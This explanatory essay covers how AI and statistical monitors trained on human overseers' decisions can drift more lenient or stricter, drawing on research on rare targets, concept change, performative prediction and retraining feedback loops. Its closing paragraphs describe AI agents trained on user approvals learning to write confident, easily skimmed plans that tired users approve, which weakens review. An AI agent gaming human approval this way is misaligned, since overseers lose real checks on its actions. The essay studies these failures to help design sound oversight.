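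*Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018) proposes removing essays with suspect scores from the training data. To find them, the researchers built a collection in which raters explained their scores in comments, and used the comments to estimate each rater's bias. A bank whose analysts close alerts without giving a reason has no such comments to use. Even if it did, deleting the doubtful closures would leave the model with few examples of the tolerated type, and it would have to extrapolate from other kinds of alert.

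### Why a model can beat its teachers

A monitor with a cutoff passes violations at a different rate than its overseers do. Suppose some violations are unmistakable (*p* = 1), and analysts catch 60 percent of them, missing the rest through inattention. The model gives them all a score of 0.6, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it catches every one. If the analysts had caught only 40 percent, the score would be 0.4 and the model would catch none. So training can eliminate a partial tolerance or make it complete. In the type B example, analysts still stop one violation in ten, but the model stops none unless someone lowers the cutoff.

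Psychologists noticed the favourable half of this effect long before modern machine learning. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each had rated 861 patients using only their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores. He then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the typical formula's predictions correlated 0.31, even though each formula was fitted only to a psychologist's ratings.

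Goldberg attributed the improvement to consistency. Clinicians get tired, bored or distracted and may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. The equation behind the comparison separates the formula's gain in consistency from its loss of skill. For the typical psychologist, the formula's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with those of the best possible linear formula, which had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses. Multiplying the two gives the model's 0.31. The psychologist's own ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the formula's scores, which would reduce the result to about 0.24, but some skill that the linear formula missed raised it to 0.28. A model is therefore more accurate than the person it imitates when that person's inconsistency lowers accuracy more than the skill missing from the model would raise it.

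The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove. Both correlations were well below the 0.46 that a formula fitted to the diagnoses could reach from the same 11 scores. Much of that gap came from psychologists giving some scales the wrong weight, and neither averaging nor modeling corrects an error that most of them share.

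The study can't show what happens to constant leniency. The psychologists had to spread their ratings over 11 steps in a fixed bell-shaped distribution, so someone inclined to call few patients psychotic couldn't show it. Correlation also ignores such differences, which Goldberg considered an advantage because he was measuring how well people ranked patients. A monitor could therefore rank items better than its overseers and still pass too many of them.

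Other studies found the same advantage. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reviewed several and knew of only one published exception. In that study, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for models of them. When Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and refitted the models, 72 percent of the models beat their loan officers. Dawes endorsed the explanation that a model extracts a judge's underlying policy from otherwise variable behavior. Whether this helps a monitor depends on the policy. If reviewers habitually close a certain kind of alert, the model will learn to do the same, even in cases where a reviewer would occasionally have investigated.

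Dawes also described a way to use experts without relying on their verdicts. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model using the features the same doctors had recorded did. A bank could likewise ask analysts to record what they see in a file, then fit a model that predicts later outcomes from those records. Where there are no outcomes, it could apply the written rule to the recorded facts, but that procedure produced the harsher labels in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment.

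### Strong models with weak supervisors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a strong language model on labels produced by a much weaker one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), their GPT-4-level model, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. This effect, called weak-to-strong generalization, raises the hope that a capable monitor could learn from tolerant overseers what a violation is and then apply the idea more strictly than they do. There is some precedent in moderation, where a classifier trained on Reddit moderators' removals found violations that the moderators had missed.

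Later work has tried to explain when the strong model, or student, improves on its supervisor. In one account that *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews, the student improves when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. In other accounts, the improvement comes from training that penalizes complicated solutions, or that stops before the student has absorbed all the errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of several of these results. Apart from a small correction, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the "misfit", the amount by which the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will improve on its supervisor.

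A student that learns linearly, such as a simple model fitted on top of a fixed representation of the data, inherits the supervisor errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, so for these students, the size of a supervisor's errors doesn't determine how many of them are copied. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. In the first, the student cannot represent the pattern of the largest errors, and its own error is 3. In the second, it can represent the pattern, and its error is 6, higher than its supervisors'.

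A capable student seems likely to copy patterned tolerance. An analyst's moods are hard to predict from the features of a transfer, but "close the alert if a small trading firm sends the money abroad the next day" is a simple rule, and a stronger model can represent more such rules. A large model may have learned from other text that this pattern suggests laundering. A few hundred labels might not override that knowledge, but many thousands of consistent ones probably would. Li and Cai's proofs don't cover training a whole neural network, so this extension of their result is a conjecture.

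Li and Cai also show why using several supervisors may not help. Comparing supervisors' answers reveals where they differ, but not the error they share. In one of their examples, two possible worlds look identical to anyone without correct labels, no matter how much unlabeled data they have or how many students they train. A student that learns from a given supervisor does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Telling the worlds apart requires some correct labels, though often fewer than training a model from scratch would.

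Experiments on images show that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels may not outperform it if the weak model's errors are concentrated in one group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied weak models trained on unbalanced data. In a standard example, most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the weak model does badly on minority groups such as cows in deserts. The researchers varied the minority group's share of the weak model's training data and, separately, of the data it labeled for the strong model. In their theory, the strong model always improved on the weak one if the two shares were equal and it had enough labels. The improvement tended to shrink as the shares diverged, and it could vanish however many labels the strong model had. Tests on several image collections,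 with various pairs of models, supported this. By analogy, a monitor might do well until a once-rare kind of violation became common, although the bias in these experiments came from unbalanced data, not leniency.

Liu and colleagues partly repaired the failures by retraining the strong model on the examples it was most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, filtering the labels before training with a network that uses the weak model's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct. Neither method transfers easily to human overseers. A bank cannot read an analyst's internal activity, and confidence does not reliably separate tolerated violations from acceptable items. A type B item with an 80 percent chance of being a violation gets a score of 0.08, which means the model is 92 percent confident that the item is acceptable. A filter that keeps the most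 confident examples would probably keep it.

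## How human overseers' standards shift over time

The calculations above assumed that each kind of violation has a fixed tolerance rate, but overseers' standards can change while the written rule stays the same. A monitor trained once on five years of decisions learns a mixture of the standards from that period, while one retrained every few months follows the latest standard. In experiments, as violations became rarer, people sometimes became more lenient and sometimes stricter.

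### Missing rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that was sometimes absent. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) repeats these figures and lists replications with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards.

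The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1 percent of all the scans showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, knowing that it was a study. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in the session. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but the researchers argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

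Such misses can result from low sensitivity, which means difficulty telling targets from other items, or from a high criterion, which means requiring a lot of evidence before reporting a target. The criterion is the human equivalent of a monitor's cutoff. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shift in criterion did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller than this average, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

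A higher criterion mainly affects doubtful cases, and a developer can recover many of those by lowering the monitor's cutoff. Misses that occur because a kind of violation is rare are harder to correct. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these 30 items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. They were in effect more lenient toward the rarest items, though none of them had decided to tolerate anything.

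### Tuning out repeated warnings

Overseers may also habituate and stop reading what is in front of them. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* defines habituation as a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not caused by tired senses or muscles. A 2021 review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. The brain's response to a repeated image also weakens. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) studied this effect with brain scans in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

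Even so, many people heed warnings they could easily dismiss. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, and concluded that warnings can work in practice. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. Because rates differ between warnings, a high approval rate may be due to poor design and isn't by itself evidence of habituation.

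As overseers habituate, their approvals depend less and less on the item under review. If every request looks alike, their tolerance should rise for all kinds of violation together. That is closer to uniform leniency, which a lower cutoff can correct. Habituation may be one reason for rising override rates in hospitals.

### Widening the category

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found a shift towards strictness. In the first study, 21 students judged 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the other, the blue share fell from 50 to 6 percent between the 200th and the 350th dot. The first group's answers stayed the same, but the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The paper uses the term "prevalence-induced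 concept change" for this tendency to widen a category to include milder examples when examples of it become rare.

The same thing happened with judgments closer to an overseer's. In one study, 48 students decided whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see threats in faces they would have passed earlier. In another, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. For one group, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, and that group came to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching.

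Participants could not easily resist the shift. It still occurred when Levari and colleagues told them that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed the category and called fewer dots blue.

Later work has confirmed the effect but found limits. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) replicated the result for colours and found that their perceived similarity also changed, even when nobody had to sort them into categories. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) reviews studies in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. It also describes a 2022 follow-up by Levari, in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category grew to include more extreme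 examples. This suggests that people judge an item partly by where it falls in the range they have recently seen. If so, a monitor that stops the most flagrant violations before anyone sees them could make the remaining minor ones look worse.

### Why rarity can push either way

The opposite results are better explained by whether people learn if they were right than by whether they notice every item. Levari and colleagues' participants noticed every item and changed where they drew the line. People searching an image may fail to notice a rare target, but the pooled results on the criterion indicate that most of the low-prevalence effect is also a change in where people draw the line.

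Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had the same people judge whether dots were blue, 600 with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent after the first 200 dots. The 51 people in the analysis then became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue without feedback, and less willing with it. A second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had started with feedback did not widen the category once the feedback stopped.

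The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too reluctant to say it, and compensate. People with feedback, they suggest, see that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, and so become more reluctant to say "blue". *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020), an experiment on checking identity documents, likewise found that rarity and feedback together changed where participants drew the line between real and fake.

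Feedback only partly explains the lenient shift. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increased the shift in search tasks by about one standard deviation, but removing feedback usually weakened the shift without reversing it. They cite studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which people without feedback showed no reliable shift in either direction.

Failure to notice also plays some part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This is evidence against the view that people mainly change their criterion, though the study relied on people's own reports of their attention.

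People may also miss rare targets because their gaze isn't drawn to them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reduced misses by mixing extra images with known targets into a search task. When there were two kinds of target, people improved more at finding the kind that appeared more often in the extra images. Eye tracking showed that their gaze was drawn towards features of that kind, while their criterion did not change. An overseer who often sees forged invoices may therefore get better at spotting them without getting better at spotting laundering.

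### What a decision log would show

Suppose overseers review 1,000 items a week and 100 of them are violations. The company then installs a monitor that blocks most violations, and only 10 of the next 1,000 items to reach the overseers are violations. In the table, the lenient case uses the radiologists' miss rates of 12 and 30 percent, and the strict case assumes that overseers also reject 30 acceptable but borderline items.

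| | Violations reviewed | Violations rejected | Acceptable items rejected | Total rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monitor | 100 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| After, same standard | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| After, more lenient | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| After, stricter | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The lenient shift is very hard to notice, because rejections fall to 7 instead of 9 and a manager would probably credit the monitor for the difference. The strict shift makes the monitor seem less effective than it is, because rejections fall by only 55 percent while violations fall by 90 percent. If the company retrains the monitor on these decisions, it learns to pass more violations after the lenient shift and to flag acceptable items after the strict one.

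Which shift occurs probably depends on what overseers hear about their decisions, and most hear about only one kind of mistake. A bank analyst may learn that a case they escalated came to nothing, but almost never that a case they closed was money laundering. If Lyu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, hearing only about false alarms should make analysts more lenient, while overseers who hear mainly about what they missed should become stricter. These predictions are extrapolations, since Lyu and colleagues left delayed and incomplete feedback to future work. But Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people flag too many scans.

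A monitor can also make violations more common in the overseers' queue. The hypothetical bank's 10,000 alerts included 400 violations, or 4 percent. If analysts see only the 2,210 alerts that the model flags, 290 are violations, or 13 percent. The low-prevalence effect would then weaken, and the analysts should catch a larger share of the violations they see. Without feedback, however, they might narrow their idea of what is suspicious, as people did when blue dots became more common. The effect on overseers therefore depends on whether a monitor blocks violations itself or selects them for people to review.

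Models do not necessarily shift in the same direction as people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence of items in which one category became rare, while the labeling rule stayed the same. The network became lenient about the rare category. On a test set in which 16 percent of items belonged to that category, it found only 61 percent of those items, and it almost never put a common item in the rare category. Larger versions behaved similarly, though all of the networks were far simpler than a commercial monitor.

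### Fatigue or a changed norm

An overseer who makes a mistake because they are tired still holds the original standard, and would probably correct the mistake after a rest. If the standard itself has shifted, a rested overseer makes the same decision again, because it no longer looks like a mistake. The standard had shifted in this way for the shuttle engineers who accepted O-ring damage.

Fatigue doesn't explain the shift that Levari and colleagues found. Participants could take a break after every 50 dots, and the group whose share of blue dots stayed constant judged just as many dots without changing its answers. The carry-over that Lyu and colleagues observed is also evidence against fatigue, since people kept the criterion they had learned with feedback after the feedback stopped. Mind wandering is closer to fatigue, because a person whose attention has drifted hasn't changed their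 mind about what counts as a target. These experiments tested people individually, mostly in a single session, so they can't show how a standard changes over years in a team whose members learn from one another.

A bank could test whether its analysts are closing alerts they once would have escalated because of fatigue or workload, or because their standards have changed. It could take alerts that the analysts escalated years ago, hide the original decisions, and give the alerts to the same analysts at the start of a shift. If they escalate the alerts again, their recent closures of similar alerts probably came from fatigue or workload. If they close them, their standards have changed, and someone would have to compare both sets of decisions with the written standard to find out whether the analysts have become too lenient or used to be too strict.

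Timestamps give a rougher indication. An approval rate that climbs during each shift and drops back the next morning suggests fatigue, which would not explain a rise from month to month at the same hour. Falling catch rates in long coding sessions could come from fatigue or habituation, and performance at the start of the next session would help show whether rest is enough to restore them. If fatigue is the cause, a developer can train the monitor mainly on decisions from early in each shift. This doesn't help if the norm has changed, because the early decisions are then as lenient as the late ones.

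## What repeated retraining does to a monitor's strictness

Retraining can make a monitor more lenient or stricter even while its overseers' standard stays the same, because the monitor affects which decisions enter the log.

### How the loop works

The hypothetical bank's monitor scores transfers and sends those above its cutoff to analysts, who escalate some and close the rest. The bank logs escalated transfers as violations and all others as acceptable, including those no analyst saw. It trains the next monitor on this log, and that monitor determines which transfers analysts see next. The bank therefore logs a violation as acceptable if the monitor doesn't flag it or an analyst closes it, and no later step corrects the label.

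A simple model, which ignores false alarms, shows how fast this can happen. Let *r* be the share of violations that the monitor flags, and *h* the share of those that overseers confirm. The log then lists a share *hr* of all violations. If the bank tunes the next monitor to flag violations at the logged rate, each round changes *r* as follows:

new *r* = *hr*.

Suppose *r* and *h* are both 0.9. Of 1,000 violations, the monitor flags 900 and the analysts confirm 810. The next monitor flags 810, and the analysts confirm 729. After five rounds of retraining, the monitor flags only 53 percent of violations, although the analysts confirmed 90 percent of the violations they saw in every round.

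The bank can counteract this by reviewing a random sample of the transfers that the monitor didn't flag. In the first round, these include 100 violations, so a random tenth of them contains about 10. If reviewers catch half of those, they find 5. Each sampled transfer represents ten, so the bank counts the 5 as 50, and the next monitor flags 860 violations instead of 810. If reviewers catch a share *g* of the violations in the sample, the rule becomes

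new *r* = *hr* + *g*(1 − *r*).

The share stops changing when *r* = *g*/(1 − *h* + *g*), which is 0.83 for *g* = 0.5 and 0.9 for *g* = 0.9.

| Retraining round | No sample | Reviewers catch 50% of sampled violations | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| 2 | 73% | 84% | 90% |
| 3 | 66% | 84% | 90% |
| 4 | 59% | 84% | 90% |
| 5 | 53% | 83% | 90% |

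The final level doesn't depend on the starting point, so the same review would also bring a monitor that started out flagging 30 percent of violations up to 83 percent. Without the weighting, the bank would count the 5 violations as 5 instead of 50, *g* would in effect be 0.05, and the monitor would end up flagging a third of violations.

### When the assumptions fail

The decline is steady only because the bank tunes each monitor to the logged rate. With a fixed cutoff, the losses would come in jumps, because a monitor can flag all violations of one kind and none of another. Once a monitor stops flagging a kind of violation, every later log lists that kind as acceptable, so the score for that kind falls towards zero.

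The model also uses one value of *h* for every violation. Suppose instead that there are two equally common kinds, and analysts confirm 99 percent of one and 50 percent of the other. After five rounds, the monitor flags 86 percent of the first kind and 3 percent of the second. The share of flagged violations that analysts confirm rises from 75 to 97 percent, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement, but it rises because the monitor now flags very few violations of the kind analysts tolerate.

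Keeping old data slows the decline. In the bank's original log, 90 percent of violations are labeled correctly. If the bank adds a log of the same size each round and trains on all the data, the monitor still flags 78 percent of violations after five rounds, compared with 53 percent if it trains only on the latest round. But the share keeps falling as new data outweighs the old.

If the bank leaves unreviewed transfers out of the training data, the monitor no longer learns from the log to pass them, and *r* could move either way. Reports from outside the loop, such as a police inquiry about an account, can return some missed violations to the data. They work like a small *g*, but only for violations that someone outside the bank notices.

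The random sample has a similar weakness. If its reviewers share the analysts' habit of closing cases like the import firm's, *g* is close to zero for that kind of violation, and the monitor may stop flagging it despite the review.

### Stability and leniency

Repeated retraining often produces a monitor that further retraining no longer changes, but that monitor may be very lenient. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models whose predictions change the data that later models learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its predictions produces the same model.

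"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. First, the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimizes, must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount *γ*. Second, the slope of the loss must change by no more than *β* for each unit of change in the model or the data. Third, a unit of change in the model must shift the data by at most *ε*, where *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which is less than 1.

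If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so successive models alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A fraud monitor might alternate like this if criminals abandoned a method whenever the monitor flagged it and returned to it once a retrained monitor stopped flagging it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also says that convergence isn't guaranteed unless all three conditions hold. The losses of deep neural networks generally aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover many commercial monitors. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from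 earlier rounds.

In the bank's case, convergence is the problem, because when *h* is 0.9 and nobody reviews unflagged transfers, the only stable value of *r* is zero. A monitor that flags nothing produces a log with no violations and fits that log perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, stable models are close to the model with the lowest error on the data that model itself brings about. A monitor that flags nothing meets that standard even though it catches no violations.

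*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) avoids this difficulty by keeping the true answer separate from the recorded one. In its framework, a company retrains a model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help. The next model improves if those decisions are closer to the truth than the previous model's recommendations, and gets worse if they are further away. The process can settle at several stable points of different quality, and a company that never checks the true answers can't tell whether it is improving or getting steadily worse. The rule for the bank's random sample fits this framework. Analysts and reviewers together recover more violations than the monitor flagged when *r* is below *g*/(1 − *h* + *g*), and fewer when *r* is above it.

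Sühr and colleagues tested how people respond to recommendations of different quality. Each of 1,408 participants solved ten knapsack problems, in which the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. People improved on the model's suggestions at many levels of quality, but they sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one suggested, even though the two were easy to compare. Paying them for better results made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated from these results that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 percent of the maximum value. The result is encouraging, but the participants could see the whole problem, whereas a bank's analysts can't improve on the monitor's decision about a transfer they never see.

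### Simulated monitors that grew stricter

The loop can also make a monitor stricter if its false alarms become labels. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive care stays and models that predict which patients will die. In the simulation, if a model wrongly predicts death and the clinician trusts it, the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies, so the false alarm is recorded as a correct prediction. If the model misses a death, the label stays accurate because the patient is treated and dies anyway.

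At each update, the researchers reset the cutoff so that the model would flag 20 percent of the patients recorded as survivors. But earlier false alarms had removed some patients from that group, so the actual false alarm rate was higher. Suppose each new model flags every patient of the type its predecessor flagged, plus 20 percent of the other patients who would survive with treatment. The false alarm rate then rises from 20 to 36, 49 and 59 percent over three updates. The rate also kept rising in the simulation when clinicians trusted the model completely.

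A standard test could miss this growth. For one type of model, the AUC stayed about the same while the false alarm rate climbed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. The researchers suggest watching instead for a sudden rise, after deployment, in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicts, because that share can rise when the model starts to influence what gets recorded.

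The false alarm rate grew more slowly when clinicians followed only some of the predictions, and faster when the model learned only from recent patients. Retraining on the past year alone was one of the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a change in the hospital's record system. For a random forest, a common type of model, yearly updates did much better than no updates when predictions didn't affect the records, but worse when they did.

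Adam, Chang and colleagues extended these simulations in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). They note that the same results would hold in the opposite direction if missed cases, rather than false alarms, changed the labels, as happens at the bank when a missed violation enters the log as acceptable. However, their experiments covered only false alarms and mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label.

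Frequent updates did significantly more harm than rare ones when the researchers discarded old data, but no more harm when they kept all of it. When the initial false alarm rate was 20 percent, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard methods of limiting how closely a network fits its data slowed the decline considerably.

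They also compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. One model began with a false alarm rate of 20 percent, and people corrected a random half of its false alarms. The other had a higher cutoff, which lowered its rate to 10 percent, and received no corrections. The first model deteriorated less. Random corrections reached patients at every level of predicted risk, while the higher cutoff removed only the errors near that cutoff. This suggests that a bank would gain more from reviewing a random sample of unflagged transfers than from lowering its cutoff slightly to catch borderline ones.

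Repairing the labels afterwards was difficult. On a set of credit-risk data, none of three methods for finding mislabeled examples did better than chance at finding the ones the loop had created. In the intensive care data, the most effective remedy was simply to drop every new patient the model had flagged. For a monitor growing more lenient, the equivalent would be to drop every item it had passed, which would usually be most of the data.

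### When prevention erases the evidence

Training on outcomes instead of decisions doesn't necessarily break the feedback loop, because a monitor's successes can also corrupt its data. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the record shows dangerous signs followed by survival. The next model then learns to underestimate the danger of those signs. Similarly, a blocked card payment never leads to a chargeback, even if it was fraudulent.

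Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this effect with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one test, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and retrained a model that predicted patient deaths after each period. They kept the cutoff where the model would catch 90 percent of deaths. If 5 percent of its correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining reduced the share of survivors the model left unflagged from 44 to 27 percent. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that, in the version of the study published in 2023, this share fell by 9 to 39 percent of its original value.

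Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also changed the outcome from survival to death for 1 percent of the patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. Most patients survive, so this could add many misleading labels. The researchers tried recording which patients had been treated because of a prediction, or removing those patients from the data, but neither fully reversed the rise in false alarms.

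The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, erring towards leniency. This led to extra false alarms because the researchers reset the cutoff to keep catching 90 percent of deaths. With the old cutoff, the models would probably have missed more deaths. Whether a corrupted model becomes stricter or more lenient in practice can therefore depend on how its operators set the cutoff.

One model can also corrupt the data for another. In a second test, Vaid and colleagues developed a model to predict patient deaths after the hospitals had used a different model to prevent kidney injuries, some of which would have been fatal. The new model raised more false alarms than one built on unaffected records, and this time it tended to overestimate risk. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* makes the general point that if a risk score already prompts people to intervene,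 a score built to replace it will be miscalibrated. If a bank discards an old monitor and trains a new one from scratch, the new one's training data may therefore still reflect the old one's effects.

Retraining can be useful when a model doesn't influence its own training data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 through a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017. Without retraining, the model had an average AUC of 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave almost the same result. The simulated predictions couldn't affect which patients the hospital had admitted, so the study shows the benefit of newer data when there is no feedback loop.

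### When monitors direct attention

Retraining can make a monitor stricter about one kind of violation and more lenient about another at the same time. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed how this can happen when police look for crime where they have found it before. In their model, an officer visits one of two neighborhoods each day, chosen by drawing a colored ball at random from an urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn, which makes future visits to that neighborhood more likely.

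If a visit to one neighborhood uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to the other 11 percent, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and the balls in the urn at the start, so it doesn't reflect the equal rates. In a simulation using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, one of two areas eventually received all the patrols, when it should have received about 57 percent. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

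The researchers' correction discards more of the crimes found in places that police visit often. If an officer goes to one of the two neighborhoods on 90 percent of days, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes found there and only 10 percent of those found in the other. In the simulations, the urn then settled at the correct split. This has the same effect as weighting each crime by how rarely police visit the area, and resembles the bank's weighting of its random sample.

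By analogy, a bank that sends analysts the kinds of alert they escalated most often in the past could end up reviewing mainly forged invoices and almost no laundering. Weighting could correct this if analysts still see some alerts of each kind. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and warn that the correction might not work otherwise. If analysts close nearly every laundering case they see, the bank can't learn how common laundering is by weighting their decisions.

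### When overseers follow the model

The calculations with *h* and *g* treat overseers' judgments as independent of the monitor, but people often adopt a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some people saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked without help. The suggestions significantly shifted people's labels toward the model's. When the researchers used the labels chosen with suggestions as the correct answers, the same model's measured performance rose significantly.

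Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People who saw suggestions took no less time than the others and were no more likely to fail simple comprehension checks. They also felt more confident. The task allowed several reasonable answers, as many judgments about suspicious transfers do, so a plausible suggestion could influence even an attentive person.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-generated labels left more wrong ones uncorrected if they had a more favourable view of AI. Those with a more negative view changed more labels that were already correct, but were more accurate overall. The people a company chooses to review a monitor's output could therefore affect how strict the next version is.

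Whether retraining makes a monitor stricter or more lenient depends on what the model suggests. If analysts defer to a monitor's flags, they confirm more false alarms, and the next monitor becomes stricter. If they close cases because of low scores, the next monitor becomes more lenient. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) tested suggested labels for video segments and recorded a deletion rate of zero. People adjusted, relabeled, split or merged the suggested segments instead. If analysts treat flags the same way, they might change the stated reason for a flag but seldom reject it.

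Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a similar loop could affect AI agents that ask users to approve their actions. An alert user might examine an agent's plan and refuse it, while a tired one approves it because the explanation reads well. If a developer treats such approvals as signs of success, training can reward the agent for confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. This can happen without the developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval no longer means that someone has checked the action.

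Retraining changes the agent in this loop, but it changes the monitor in the bank's loop. If a company trained both on the same approvals, the agent could learn to present its actions in ways that tired users accept, and the monitor could learn to treat those actions as acceptable.

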